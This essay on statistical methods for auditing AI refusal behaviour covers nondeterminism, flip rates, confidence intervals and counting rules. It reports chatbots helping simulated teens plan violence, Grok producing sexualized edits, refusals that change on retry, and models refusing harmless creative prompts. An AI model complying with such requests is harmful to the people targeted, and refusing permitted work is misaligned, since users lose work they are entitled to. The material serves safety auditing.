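The same prompt can get different replies even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of additions can change the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Servers process requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions inside the model. This usually doesn't change the reply. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher,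 and every later token depends on that choice.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much hosted models vary under settings that should make them repeatable. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, but for only 50% of college math questions. Its ten replies to a math question were never all identical, character for character.

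The researchers could only guess at the cause, since they had no access to the companies' servers. When they ran one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its output was the same every time. This suggests the variation came from how the hosting services ran the models.

Refusals may be steadier than math answers. Atil and colleagues found that longer replies were less stable, and a chatbot often commits to refusing in its first few words, before small differences have had much chance to grow. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports findings that fit this explanation. When the researchers repeated runs with greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, but the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out, so the overall results moved little.

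Even those percentages may overstate the effect, because some apparent changes are scoring errors. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three small open models at temperature 0 and varied the batch size. Under automated scoring, the label changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate flips and judged only 17 to be genuine, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where a model had refused both times in different words. No second person checked these judgments, so the 0.16% is approximate.

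A follow-up test gives good evidence that batching caused at least some of the flips. Kadadekar reran 55 of the flagged cases with standard server software, and 22 changed label. None changed when the rerun used a setting that keeps the arithmetic the same for any batch size.

Flip rates across a wider set of 15 models ranged from zero to 2.39%, but these figures come from automated scoring alone. If the same share of these flips were genuine as among the 63 candidates, the highest rate would be about 0.6%. Models whose wording changed more under batching also tended to change their refusals more (correlation 0.91). All the models were far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, so the rates may not apply to those chatbots.

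### Different versions for different users

A company can change its product without telling anyone. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates and changes to server software, along with batching, as reasons commercial APIs can return different outputs for identical requests. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports that OpenAI updated its content filters after the researchers ran their DALL-E experiment but before they generated more images from the same prompts.

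Companies can also run two versions at once and send some users to each, for example to try out a new model. Suppose the old version always refuses the hijab edit, the new one always accepts it, and 10% of accounts get the new one. An auditor with a single account could send the prompt a hundred times and get the same result every time, while a colleague with another account gets the opposite. Testing from more accounts might reveal this difference, which repeating the prompt on one account would not.

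The interface can make a similar difference. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models to make AI-generated faces look like members of a particular race and sexual orientation. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini made most of these edits in tests between December 2025 and January 2026, but GPT's web version was declining such requests in March. The researchers informally repeated some of their tests as late as August and saw the same patterns, so the gap probably reflects a difference between the two products more than a change over time.

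The table shows how much control an outside auditor has over each source of variation.

| Source | What the auditor can fix | What the auditor can record | What usually stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word choice | Temperature or seed, in some APIs | The settings used | An app's settings |
| Starting noise | The seed, in open models | The finished picture | The noise in commercial products |
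| Prompt rewriting | The rewriting model, in a few APIs | The rewritten prompt, if the API returns it | The rewritten prompt in apps |
| Filter scores | Nothing in most products | Any stage or category given for a block | The score and the threshold |
| Batching and rounding | The server software, on the auditor's own machines | The time of each trial | The other requests in the batch |
| Model version | A dated version, in some APIs | The model name shown | Silent updates and the routing of accounts |

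Testers and ordinary users of a consumer app can control almost none of this, so an auditor who wants to know what users experience should keep the default settings and measure how much the answers vary.

### Larsen's test of four open models

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (revised October 2026) measures how much random word choice affects refusals. Larsen tested four open text models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

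The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changed at least once. Over all 20 runs, it ranged from 18% to 28% across models. The other columns of the table cover the five runs at a single temperature.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
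| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Copyright requests were the least stable. Larsen called a prompt unstable if its most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. Of the 112 copyright-related prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the sorting is unlikely to explain a gap this large. One plausible explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm and much less on whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. A prompt set with more copyright requests would have produced a higher flip rate from the same models.

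The average flip rate over all 20 runs was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, so more than half of the prompts that flipped only ever moved between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as compliance gave a rate of 17.8%.

The choice of judge also affected the result. Larsen used two judges, whose labels agreed with a kappa of 0.62. On the two models that both judges labeled, the flip rate was 26.8%, and it fell to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which they agreed. That drop is an imprecise measure of judge error, because discarding disputed responses also removes some that really were borderline.

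Larsen found that a single run matched the majority 92.5% of the time overall, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures come from Llama alone, and they are somewhat inflated because the single run is itself one of the runs that determine the majority (20 overall, or five at a fixed temperature). If a model refused a prompt half the time and complied the other half, one run would match the majority of its own five about 69% of the time on average, while a new run would match it only half the time.

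These results led Larsen to qualify the advice to run every prompt three times. In the revised abstract, Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, where three runs reach only about 95% agreement. For auditors who pool several temperatures, Larsen recommends ten. The paper's conclusion still gives three as a general minimum, which is too few at temperature 1 by the abstract's standard.

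### What a flip rate measures

A flip rate grows with the number of runs. If a system accepts a prompt with probability p, the chance that n independent runs include both an acceptance and a refusal is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt has a 5% chance of being accepted on each run, the chance of seeing both an acceptance and a refusal is 23% with five runs, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100. Two auditors could therefore report very different flip rates for the same system because one repeated each prompt more often. For the same reason, Llama's flip rate of 27.3% over 20 runs is not directly comparable with its 23.6% over five runs at temperature 1.

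*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples of each prompt at each temperature and concluded that small samples underestimate the risk of failure. A small sample is more likely to miss a rare failure entirely. It also makes an average acceptance rate less precise, but does not tend to make it too low.

The chance that two runs of the same prompt give different results is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the chatbot accepts the prompt. If p is 5%, that chance is 9.5%. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't tend to raise it, so auditors can compare results even if they used different numbers of runs.

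Pooling runs from different temperatures can also make a model look less consistent than it is at any one setting. If a model always refuses a prompt at temperature 0 and always gives a partial answer at temperature 1, the prompt counts as a flip over all 20 runs, even though the result never changes at either temperature. For a product that runs at one temperature, the rate at that temperature is closer to what its users experience than the pooled rate is.

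The rates at temperature 0 also need care, because the judge caused some of the flips. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts at temperature 0, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts, which is at least a ninth of the model's 81 flips. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would have produced about 51 of the 81. This is a rough extrapolation from nine cases, but it means the judge could account for most of Qwen 2.5's apparent instability at temperature 0. Llama's figure is more reliable, since the judge gave mixed labels for only one of 643 prompts with identical responses.

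### Repeated runs on image products

Larsen tested small text-writing models without separate filters, and acknowledges that larger models may behave differently. A multimodal product could be less stable because it has more random steps, or more stable because its maker has trained it more thoroughly on borderline requests. Few researchers have tested this by repeating image requests and recording the refusals.

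Datta and colleagues sent the same picture and instruction five times under identical conditions. OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request, while Gemini's results were consistent. But Gemini failed to return a picture for only five of the 8,016 requests in the main experiment, so its results had little room to vary. OpenAI's model refused about 24%. The comparison shows that a commercial image model's refusals can vary between identical trials, but not that Gemini would be more consistent on requests that are equally borderline for it.

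Older results for DALL-E 3 also suggest that the same prompt can get different answers. Urman and colleagues tried to generate five pictures for every prompt in early 2025, retrying after refusals, and report a refusal rate of 72% for the 20 political prompts about China in Simplified Chinese. If DALL-E 3 had always refused some of these prompts and always accepted the rest, the rate should have been a multiple of 5%, so at least one prompt probably had mixed results.

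Larger studies often leave out the repeats needed to measure how often a model's answer to the same prompt changes. Yang and colleagues reran requests only after technical errors. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, sent 1,809 prompts to 14 image models and asked for a second picture only if the model had not refused the first, so their data can't show how often a refused prompt would have succeeded on another trial. Chan and Allen (2026), in *HYPE-EDIT-1*, generated ten results for each of 100 editing tasks to measure the quality of the edits, and the same design would work well for measuring refusals.

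*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, also provides some anecdotal evidence. It reports that models refused several harmless creative prompts. Some of these prompts worked when the researchers tried again, but others were still refused, including four that Fable 5 wrongly treated as requests for harmful cyber content.

### Which sources matter most for refusals

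How close a prompt is to the boundary between acceptance and refusal matters more than any single source of randomness. In *The Violation State* (2026), researchers sent each of four harmless image prompts in ten separate control conversations, and a multimodal chatbot accepted all 40 requests. The chatbot's wording, and probably its pictures, still varied, but not enough to cause a refusal.

For borderline text prompts, random word choice is the largest source of variation that researchers have measured. The average flip rate in Larsen's test rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, though part of the 7.8% was judge error. Batching looks minor by comparison. At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%, it would change about one or two results in an audit of 1,000 prompts.

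Prompt rewriting and starting noise may matter more for image products than the text studies suggest, because they change what the filters inspect. Nobody appears to have measured how much each contributes to refusals. That would require varying the noise while holding the rewritten prompt fixed, then varying the rewritten prompt while holding the noise fixed, which the main commercial products don't allow.

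Routing between versions could affect an individual auditor's results more than all of these other causes, since it can change the probability that a prompt is accepted from 0 to 1. It is also the hardest to detect, because the results from one account may look perfectly consistent.

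## How many prompts and how many repeats

An auditor with time for 400 trials might send 400 prompts once each, 80 prompts five times each or 20 prompts twenty times each. All three plans give the right acceptance rate on average, but the result of any one audit is likely to be much further off with 20 prompts than with 400. Repeats reduce the uncertainty that comes from the system varying its answers to the same prompt, but not the uncertainty that comes from which prompts the auditor happened to choose.

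### Two sources of error

Suppose the auditor picks k prompts at random from a large collection and sends each one n times in clean sessions. Each trial scores 1 if the chatbot accepts the prompt and 0 if it refuses. For a prompt with acceptance probability p, the variance of a single score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), and averaging n independent repeats divides that variance by n. If W is the average of p(1 − p) over the whole collection, then the variance in a prompt's measured rate due to the limited number of repeats is, on average, W/n.

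The prompts also differ from one another. If B is the variance of p between prompts, the measured rate of one randomly chosen prompt varies around the collection's average with variance B + W/n. Averaging over k prompts divides this by k:

variance of the average rate = B/k + W/(kn)

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding repeats shrinks only the term containing W. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average.

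B and W always add up to P(1 − P), where P is the average acceptance probability. For example, a system that accepted 30% of the prompts about 83% of the time and the rest about 7% of the time would have roughly P = 0.30, B = 0.12 and W = 0.09. The table shows the standard errors these values give for the three plans, in percentage points.

| Plan | Error as an estimate for the whole collection | Error as an estimate for the tested prompts only |
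|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, once each | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 80 prompts, five times each | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 prompts, twenty times each | 7.9 | 1.5 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so if an audit of 20 prompts found a refusal rate of 30%, the interval for the whole collection's rate would run from about 15% to 45%. More repeats would hardly narrow it, because even with unlimited repeats, the choice of those 20 prompts would leave a standard error of 7.7 points.

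The design effect expresses the same loss as a ratio. It is the variance of the average divided by the variance that the same number of fully independent trials would give:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × within-prompt correlation

The within-prompt correlation, B/(B + W), measures how alike two trials of the same prompt tend to be. Here it is 0.57. With twenty repeats the design effect is 11.9, so 400 trials give about as much information about the collection as 34 independent ones. An auditor who puts 400 into the usual formula will report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

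Design effects in real studies can be large. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) examines language models that answer opinion surveys as imaginary people. Four demographic attributes define each person, so 500 respondents came from only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. Treating the prompt rather than the respondent as the unit made the median interval 2.27 times as wide, a design effect of about 5. The intervals widened least, by less than a factor of two, for questions about life events, where the model's answers to the same prompt varied more.

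The researchers used a clustered bootstrap, which doesn't require estimates of B and W. A computer draws prompts at random from the tested set, with replacement, takes all the results for each prompt it draws, and calculates the average rate. It repeats this a thousand times or more and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a 37,000-run audit of the brands that AI systems recommend, used the same method for comparisons based on 750 runs of 50 prompts. The intervals were appreciably wider than intervals calculated as if every observation were independent.

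### Fixed and sampled prompt sets

The 1.5-point figures in the table apply if the claim concerns only the prompts that the auditor tested. The choice of prompts then adds no error, so B drops out and the variance is W/(kn). This formula suits an audit of how often ChatGPT makes the hijab edit, or of whether a product passes a regulator's fixed list of requests, but not a claim about portrait requests in general. Using it for such a claim is the kind of mistake psychologists call the "fixed-effect fallacy". *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to researchers who take one response as representative of everything a prompt can produce.

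In an intermediate case, the auditor tests a random sample of a finite list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives the variance for this case. The between-prompt term is multiplied by the share of the list left untested. If the 80 prompts in the example came from a list of 100, the standard error for the full list would be 2.3 points instead of 4.2. Testing the other 20 prompts as well would remove the between-prompt term.

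Treating the prompts as a sample from a larger set is fully justified if they were drawn at random from a defined collection, such as a log of real requests. Outside auditors rarely have such a collection, and usually write the prompts themselves or take them from an existing benchmark. The formula can still roughly estimate how much the result would change with another set of similar prompts, but it can't correct for an auditor's tendency to write unusually provocative ones. If an auditor makes 100 prompts by putting ten garments into ten sentences, the results may depend mostly on the garment, and the effective number of prompts is then closer to ten.

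Drawing an equal number of prompts from each category guarantees that every category is covered, but may improve precision only a little. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) broke down the variance of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between categories, the only part that balancing removes, accounted for 7.7% of the variance, while differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2%.

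### Why a few repeats are worth having

If the number of trials is fixed and the supply of free prompts is unlimited, the variance is always lowest with one trial per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different measurement whose variance has the same two parts. Repeats can add very little. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites a fitted model in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

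With one trial per prompt, an auditor can't tell whether any prompts get mixed answers, which also limits the precision they can report for a fixed list. In the example, the true standard error for 400 fixed prompts sent once each is 1.5 points, but the auditor doesn't know W and has to assume a figure closer to 2.3.

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose repeating only a random subset of tasks. In their example, an evaluator wants a model's average score over 880 coding tasks with five runs each, but can carry out only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. The evaluator runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the remaining runs would probably give similar results, and the interval around the average can be narrower. The researchers tested the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, again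 using 1,100 runs. It gave narrower intervals on average than a random sample of all the runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

A refusal audit with 400 trials could do something similar by sending 320 prompts once and repeating a random 80 of them. Under the sampled reading, the standard error would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5 points. The auditor could then estimate W as half the share of repeated pairs that disagree, because two trials of a prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). In the example, about 14 of the 80 pairs would disagree.

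The auditor has to choose which prompts to repeat before seeing any results, so that the repeats don't become retries of refused prompts.

### When every trial fails

A system that refuses a prompt every time in an audit may still accept it occasionally. If the acceptance probability is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

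upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system refuses a prompt in all five trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its acceptance rate is 45%, so five refusals are compatible with accepting the prompt almost half the time. If every trial is a refusal, the limit is 26% after ten trials and 5% after 60. For larger numbers of trials (n), it is close to 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this standard to safety tests. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a harmful response, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough. It quickly becomes too small for rarer harms. A clean result on all 520 prompts is 77% as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it gives almost no reason to prefer the lower figure. Kaur calculates that if one rate is twice the other and both are below about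 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean trials would be too few to halve the odds of the higher one. For harms this rare, a larger benchmark is of little use, and a developer needs another kind of evidence.

These limits also depend on how the trials are divided among prompts. If the system refuses one prompt in all 60 trials, the upper limit on that prompt's acceptance probability is just below 5%. If it refuses 60 randomly chosen prompts, each tried once, the same limit applies to the average acceptance probability across the collection. Refusing three prompts twenty times each provides much less information about the collection. If the system always gives the same answer to a given prompt, those 60 trials count as only three, and the upper limit is 63%.

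### Intervals for small samples

The textbook 95% confidence interval for n trials is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). It works well with hundreds of trials and a rate that isn't close to 0 or 1, but refusal audits often have fewer trials and rates near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each possible true rate p instead of from the observed rate. It includes every p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities instead of the approximation and includes every p for which the observed result would not be in the most extreme 2.5% on either side.

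| Accepted | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 35% to 93% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% | 60% to 79% |

With no acceptances in ten trials, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. With nine acceptances, it gives an impossible upper limit of 109%. The three methods nearly agree by 100 trials. The exact upper limit for zero acceptances in ten is 31%, rather than the one-sided limit of 26%, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for errors in each direction.

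If a prompt has a true acceptance probability of 10% and is run ten times, the textbook 95% interval contains the true value only 65% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it 93% of the time and the exact interval 99%. Wilson is a good default for estimating a rate, while the exact interval is wider but suits a claim that needs guaranteed coverage.

Neither method corrects for correlation between trials. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of chatbots and domestic abuse, reports Wilson intervals based on 1,600 prompts per model, with five wordings of each of 320 scenarios. If a model responded the same way to all five wordings of each scenario, the 1,600 prompts would provide no more information about such scenarios in general than 320 would, and the intervals should be 2.2 times as wide.

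*The Violation State* uses exact intervals, which can also be too narrow when results from the same conversation are related. The chatbot accepted all 40 control requests, which gives an interval of 0% to 8.8% for the refusal rate. But those requests came from only ten conversations. If something about each conversation determined all four of its results, the effective sample size would be ten, and the interval would extend to 31%.

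### Testing Reuters' two rounds

Reuters' requests for sexualized edits succeeded in 45 of 55 trials in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, or 82% and 67%. A significance test shows how easily chance could produce such a drop. If Grok's acceptance probability was the same in both rounds, the best estimate of it is the combined rate, 74 of 98, or 75.5%. The standard error of the difference between the rounds is then

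√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) = 0.088

The observed difference of 0.144 is about 1.6 standard errors (z = 1.6). With no real change, a gap at least this big in either direction would appear about 10% of the time (p = 0.10). Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small counts, gives 15%. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3.

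The result is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because the test had little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference. If acceptance had truly fallen from 82% to 67%, rounds of this size would have given a significant result only a little more than a third of the time. They could reliably detect only a much larger fall, of about 26 points. The number of trials needed for 80% power is approximately

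trials per round = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With Reuters' unrounded rates, the answer is about 140 trials per round, roughly three times as many as the reporters ran.

Even that assumes 98 independent trials. Nine reporters supplied the photos, and a photo or scenario that worked once may have been more likely to work again. If this produced a design effect of 2, z would drop to about 1.2 and the requirement would double to about 280 trials per round. Reuters' 82% remains strong evidence that Grok often made such pictures in mid-January, but the data can't show whether it made them less often two weeks later.

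### Three samples against a hundred

Keita Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tests how much a few samples per prompt can miss. It borrows its approach from engineers, who sometimes run electronic parts under stress to make rare faults appear sooner. Broadwater sent about 90 prompts on risky subjects, five from each of 18 categories, to four text models at temperature 0. Each model received each prompt three times in one phase and 100 times in another. A judge model labeled the responses. A response to a harmful request counted as a failure if it did harm, made no sense or avoided the request without clearly refusing.

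*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a second paper on the same study, puts the number of prompts at about 225. In it, Broadwater reports that 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures in three samples. A small group of combinations produced most of the failures, and some failed all three times. The share with no failures was bound to fall with more samples, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing three trials but only a 37% chance of passing 100.

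Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, which is a reasonable guide for an average over the whole set. Ninety prompts with 20 repeats make 1,800 trials, and at failure rates of 20% or less the randomness of the answers contributes a standard error of less than one point. But for a single prompt that fails 20% of the time, the standard error is still 9 points after 20 samples and 6 after 50. The choice of prompts adds a separate error that no number of repeats can reduce. If B were 0.12, as in the earlier example, that error would be 3.7 points with 90 prompts. Broadwater's error bars for the comparison between temperatures include it because they come from a bootstrap over prompts.

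With three samples per prompt, Google's Gemma 3N scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety in the study and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 samples, they failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the safety score gives half credit to a response that avoids a harmful request without refusing it. On that scale, Gemma's 100-sample results would average about 0.88, still well below 0.978. Sampling error in 270 trials of the same prompts at the same temperature is very unlikely to explain the remaining gap, so the two phases probably differed in some other way. The study supports using many repeats to find intermittent failures, but it does not establish that three-sample averages tend to overstate safety.

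Repeating text prompts is cheap. Broadwater estimates that testing 225 prompts costs $0.06 per model with three samples each and $0.95 with 50, including the judge. Image requests and manual tests of an app can be far more expensive per trial, so the number of repeats matters more there. Broadwater also warns that repeated responses may be linked, for example through temporary conditions on a company's servers. Intervals that assume independence would then be too narrow.

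### Two runs of each scenario

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a text-only test of how ten chatbots respond to users who appear to be planning violence. According to peq42's *AI chatbots help teen users plan shootings in new investigation*, the researchers wrote 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, and used one fictional teenage account for each country. Each scenario had four questions, and the researchers graded only the answers to the last two, which asked for practical information.

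Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports two runs of each combination and 720 responses in total. This fits 72 responses from each of ten chatbots, with 18 scenarios, two graded questions per scenario and two runs of each question.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, on average, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that ChatGPT helped 61% of the time. Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases.

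OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. It named no particular flaw in the comments the newspaper reported. Google said that the tests used an older model that no longer ran Gemini, and that the chatbot had responded appropriately to some of the prompts. Its main objection is about whether the results still applied in March, and does not undermine the December measurement. Meta said it had fixed the problem. Gizmodo also doubted the test's statistical rigor, although it found the results alarming.

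The number of responses makes the test look more precise than it is. If Claude's 72 responses were independent, the Wilson interval for its refusal rate would run from 57% to 78%. But the two graded questions came from the same conversation, and the second run repeated the same scenarios. If each scenario determined all four of its results, the effective sample would be 18 and the interval would run from 45% to 85%. The effective sample is probably between 18 and 72. For Perplexity, which never refused, the one-sided upper limit on the refusal rate is 4% with 72 independent responses and 15% with 18. The difference between Claude and Perplexity therefore holds under either assumption.

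One headline finding is less secure. CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), say that 80% of the chatbots assisted in more than half of the tests. ChatGPT is one of those eight, but the interval around its 61% reaches down to about 50% even if all its responses were independent, so a rerun could plausibly put it at half or below. CCDH also wrote the 18 scenarios for the test, so the rates describe those scenarios and don't show how often chatbots help people who are planning violence.

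Asking each question twice can reveal whether a chatbot's answers vary. Claude refused 49 times across two runs of 36 questions. Because 49 is odd, it must have refused at least one question in one run but not the other. Counting how many of the 36 pairs of answers disagreed would be enough to estimate W for each chatbot, and therefore how much of the uncertainty came from random variation in the answers.

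Two runs give little information about any particular question, however. A chatbot that refuses a question half the time will give the same result in both runs half the time. After two refusals in two runs, the upper limit on the chance of some other response is still 78%. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples, but this does not solve the problem because the recommendation is meant for finding a prompt's most common label. Three refusals in three runs may identify that label correctly, but the upper limit on the chance of acceptance is still 63%.

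### Dividing a fixed budget

An auditor should first decide what question the audit needs to answer, then divide the trials between prompts and repeats to suit it. The table applies this to a budget of 400 trials.

| Audit question | How to spend 400 trials |
|---|---|
| How often does the system accept requests of this kind? | 320 randomly chosen prompts, with a second trial for a random 80 |
| How often does it accept these particular prompts? | The same number of repeats for every prompt on the list |
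| How consistent are its answers overall? | 200 prompts, twice each |
| Which prompts get mixed answers? | About 40 prompts, ten times each |
| Can it produce this content at all? | Many different prompts, stopping at the first confirmed acceptance |
| Does the rate differ between two systems or dates? | 200 prompts on each side, once each, if the expected gap is large enough |

Estimating a single prompt's acceptance probability to within about 10 points can take nearly 100 trials, so 400 trials cover only about four prompts at that precision. Ten repeats are usually enough to detect mixed answers. For a prompt with a 30% chance of acceptance, ten trials will include both an acceptance and a failure 97% of the time, but for one with a 5% chance, they will do so only 40% of the time.

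Stopping at the first acceptance does not give an acceptance rate, and counting a prompt as accepted if any of several attempts worked does not measure the acceptance rate per attempt. An auditor comparing two rates should calculate the statistical power before starting. With 200 trials on each side and acceptance rates near 30%, the audit can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

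Someone also has to write each new prompt and check that it is harmless. If preparing a prompt takes c times as much work as running a trial, the most efficient number of trials per prompt for estimating the average over a wider collection of prompts is about √(c × W/B). With the values from the first example, that is one trial per prompt if preparing a prompt takes as much work as running a trial, three if it takes ten times as much and nine if it takes a hundred times as much. An auditor who doesn't know W and B can estimate them roughly from a pilot of about 30 prompts, each sent twice.

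## Several attempts and several images per prompt

An auditor who sends each prompt several times has to combine the results into one figure, and the choice of rule can nearly triple that figure. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot ten image requests, five times each, in clean sessions. The chatbot never accepts six of the requests, accepts two of them 10% of the time and one of them 50% of the time, and always accepts the last. The table shows the average result under four counting rules.

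| Counting rule | Question it answers | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | How often does someone who asks once get the picture? | 17% of prompts |
| Average over attempts | The same question, with less noise | 17% of trials |
| Any-of-5 | How many of these requests can a user get within five tries? | 28% of prompts |
| All-of-5 | How many of these requests work every time? | 10% of prompts |

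The first-attempt rate and the average have the same expected value because every attempt at a prompt has the same chance of success. For these ten prompts, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points with one attempt each and 2.9 with five.

The any-of-k rule counts a prompt as accepted if at least one of k attempts worked. It suits an audit of forbidden pictures, since someone who badly wants one probably won't give up after one refusal. The all-of-k rule requires every attempt to work, which matters more to a business that wants to build a product on the chatbot. In the example, only the prompt that always works is likely to pass. The one that works half the time has a 3% chance of being accepted five times in a row.

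Both rules can also apply to refusals. If every failure in the example is a refusal, the chatbot refuses 90% of the prompts at least once and 72% of them every time. *OVERT* used both kinds of threshold to select its prompts. It sent each candidate prompt to one model eight times and set a minimum refusal rate for each category. Prompts about privacy needed only one refusal in eight, while prompts about illegal activities needed eight. A prompt that the model refuses 20% of the time has an 83% chance of meeting the privacy threshold and almost no chance of meeting the one for illegal activities.

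The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. If one chatbot always accepts three of ten prompts and never accepts the others, its average acceptance rate and its any-of-5 rate are both 30%. A second chatbot that has a 10% chance of accepting each prompt on each attempt has an average of 10% but an any-of-5 rate of 41%.

### Why the average can't replace any-of-k

If a single prompt has acceptance probability p, the chance of at least one acceptance in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Using the average rate for a set of prompts in this formula can overstate the chance. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%, more than twice the correct figure of 28%.

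The shortcut treats all ten prompts as if each had a 17% chance. But six of them always fail and one always works, so extra attempts don't change their results. Raising a prompt's probability from 0 to 17% adds 61 points to its any-of-5 chance, while raising it from 17% to 100% adds only 39. When prompts differ, the shortcut therefore overestimates the below-average prompts by more than it underestimates the above-average ones. The correct method is to calculate the any-of-k chance for each prompt and then average, which is how *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a study of repeated attempts by language models, defines it.

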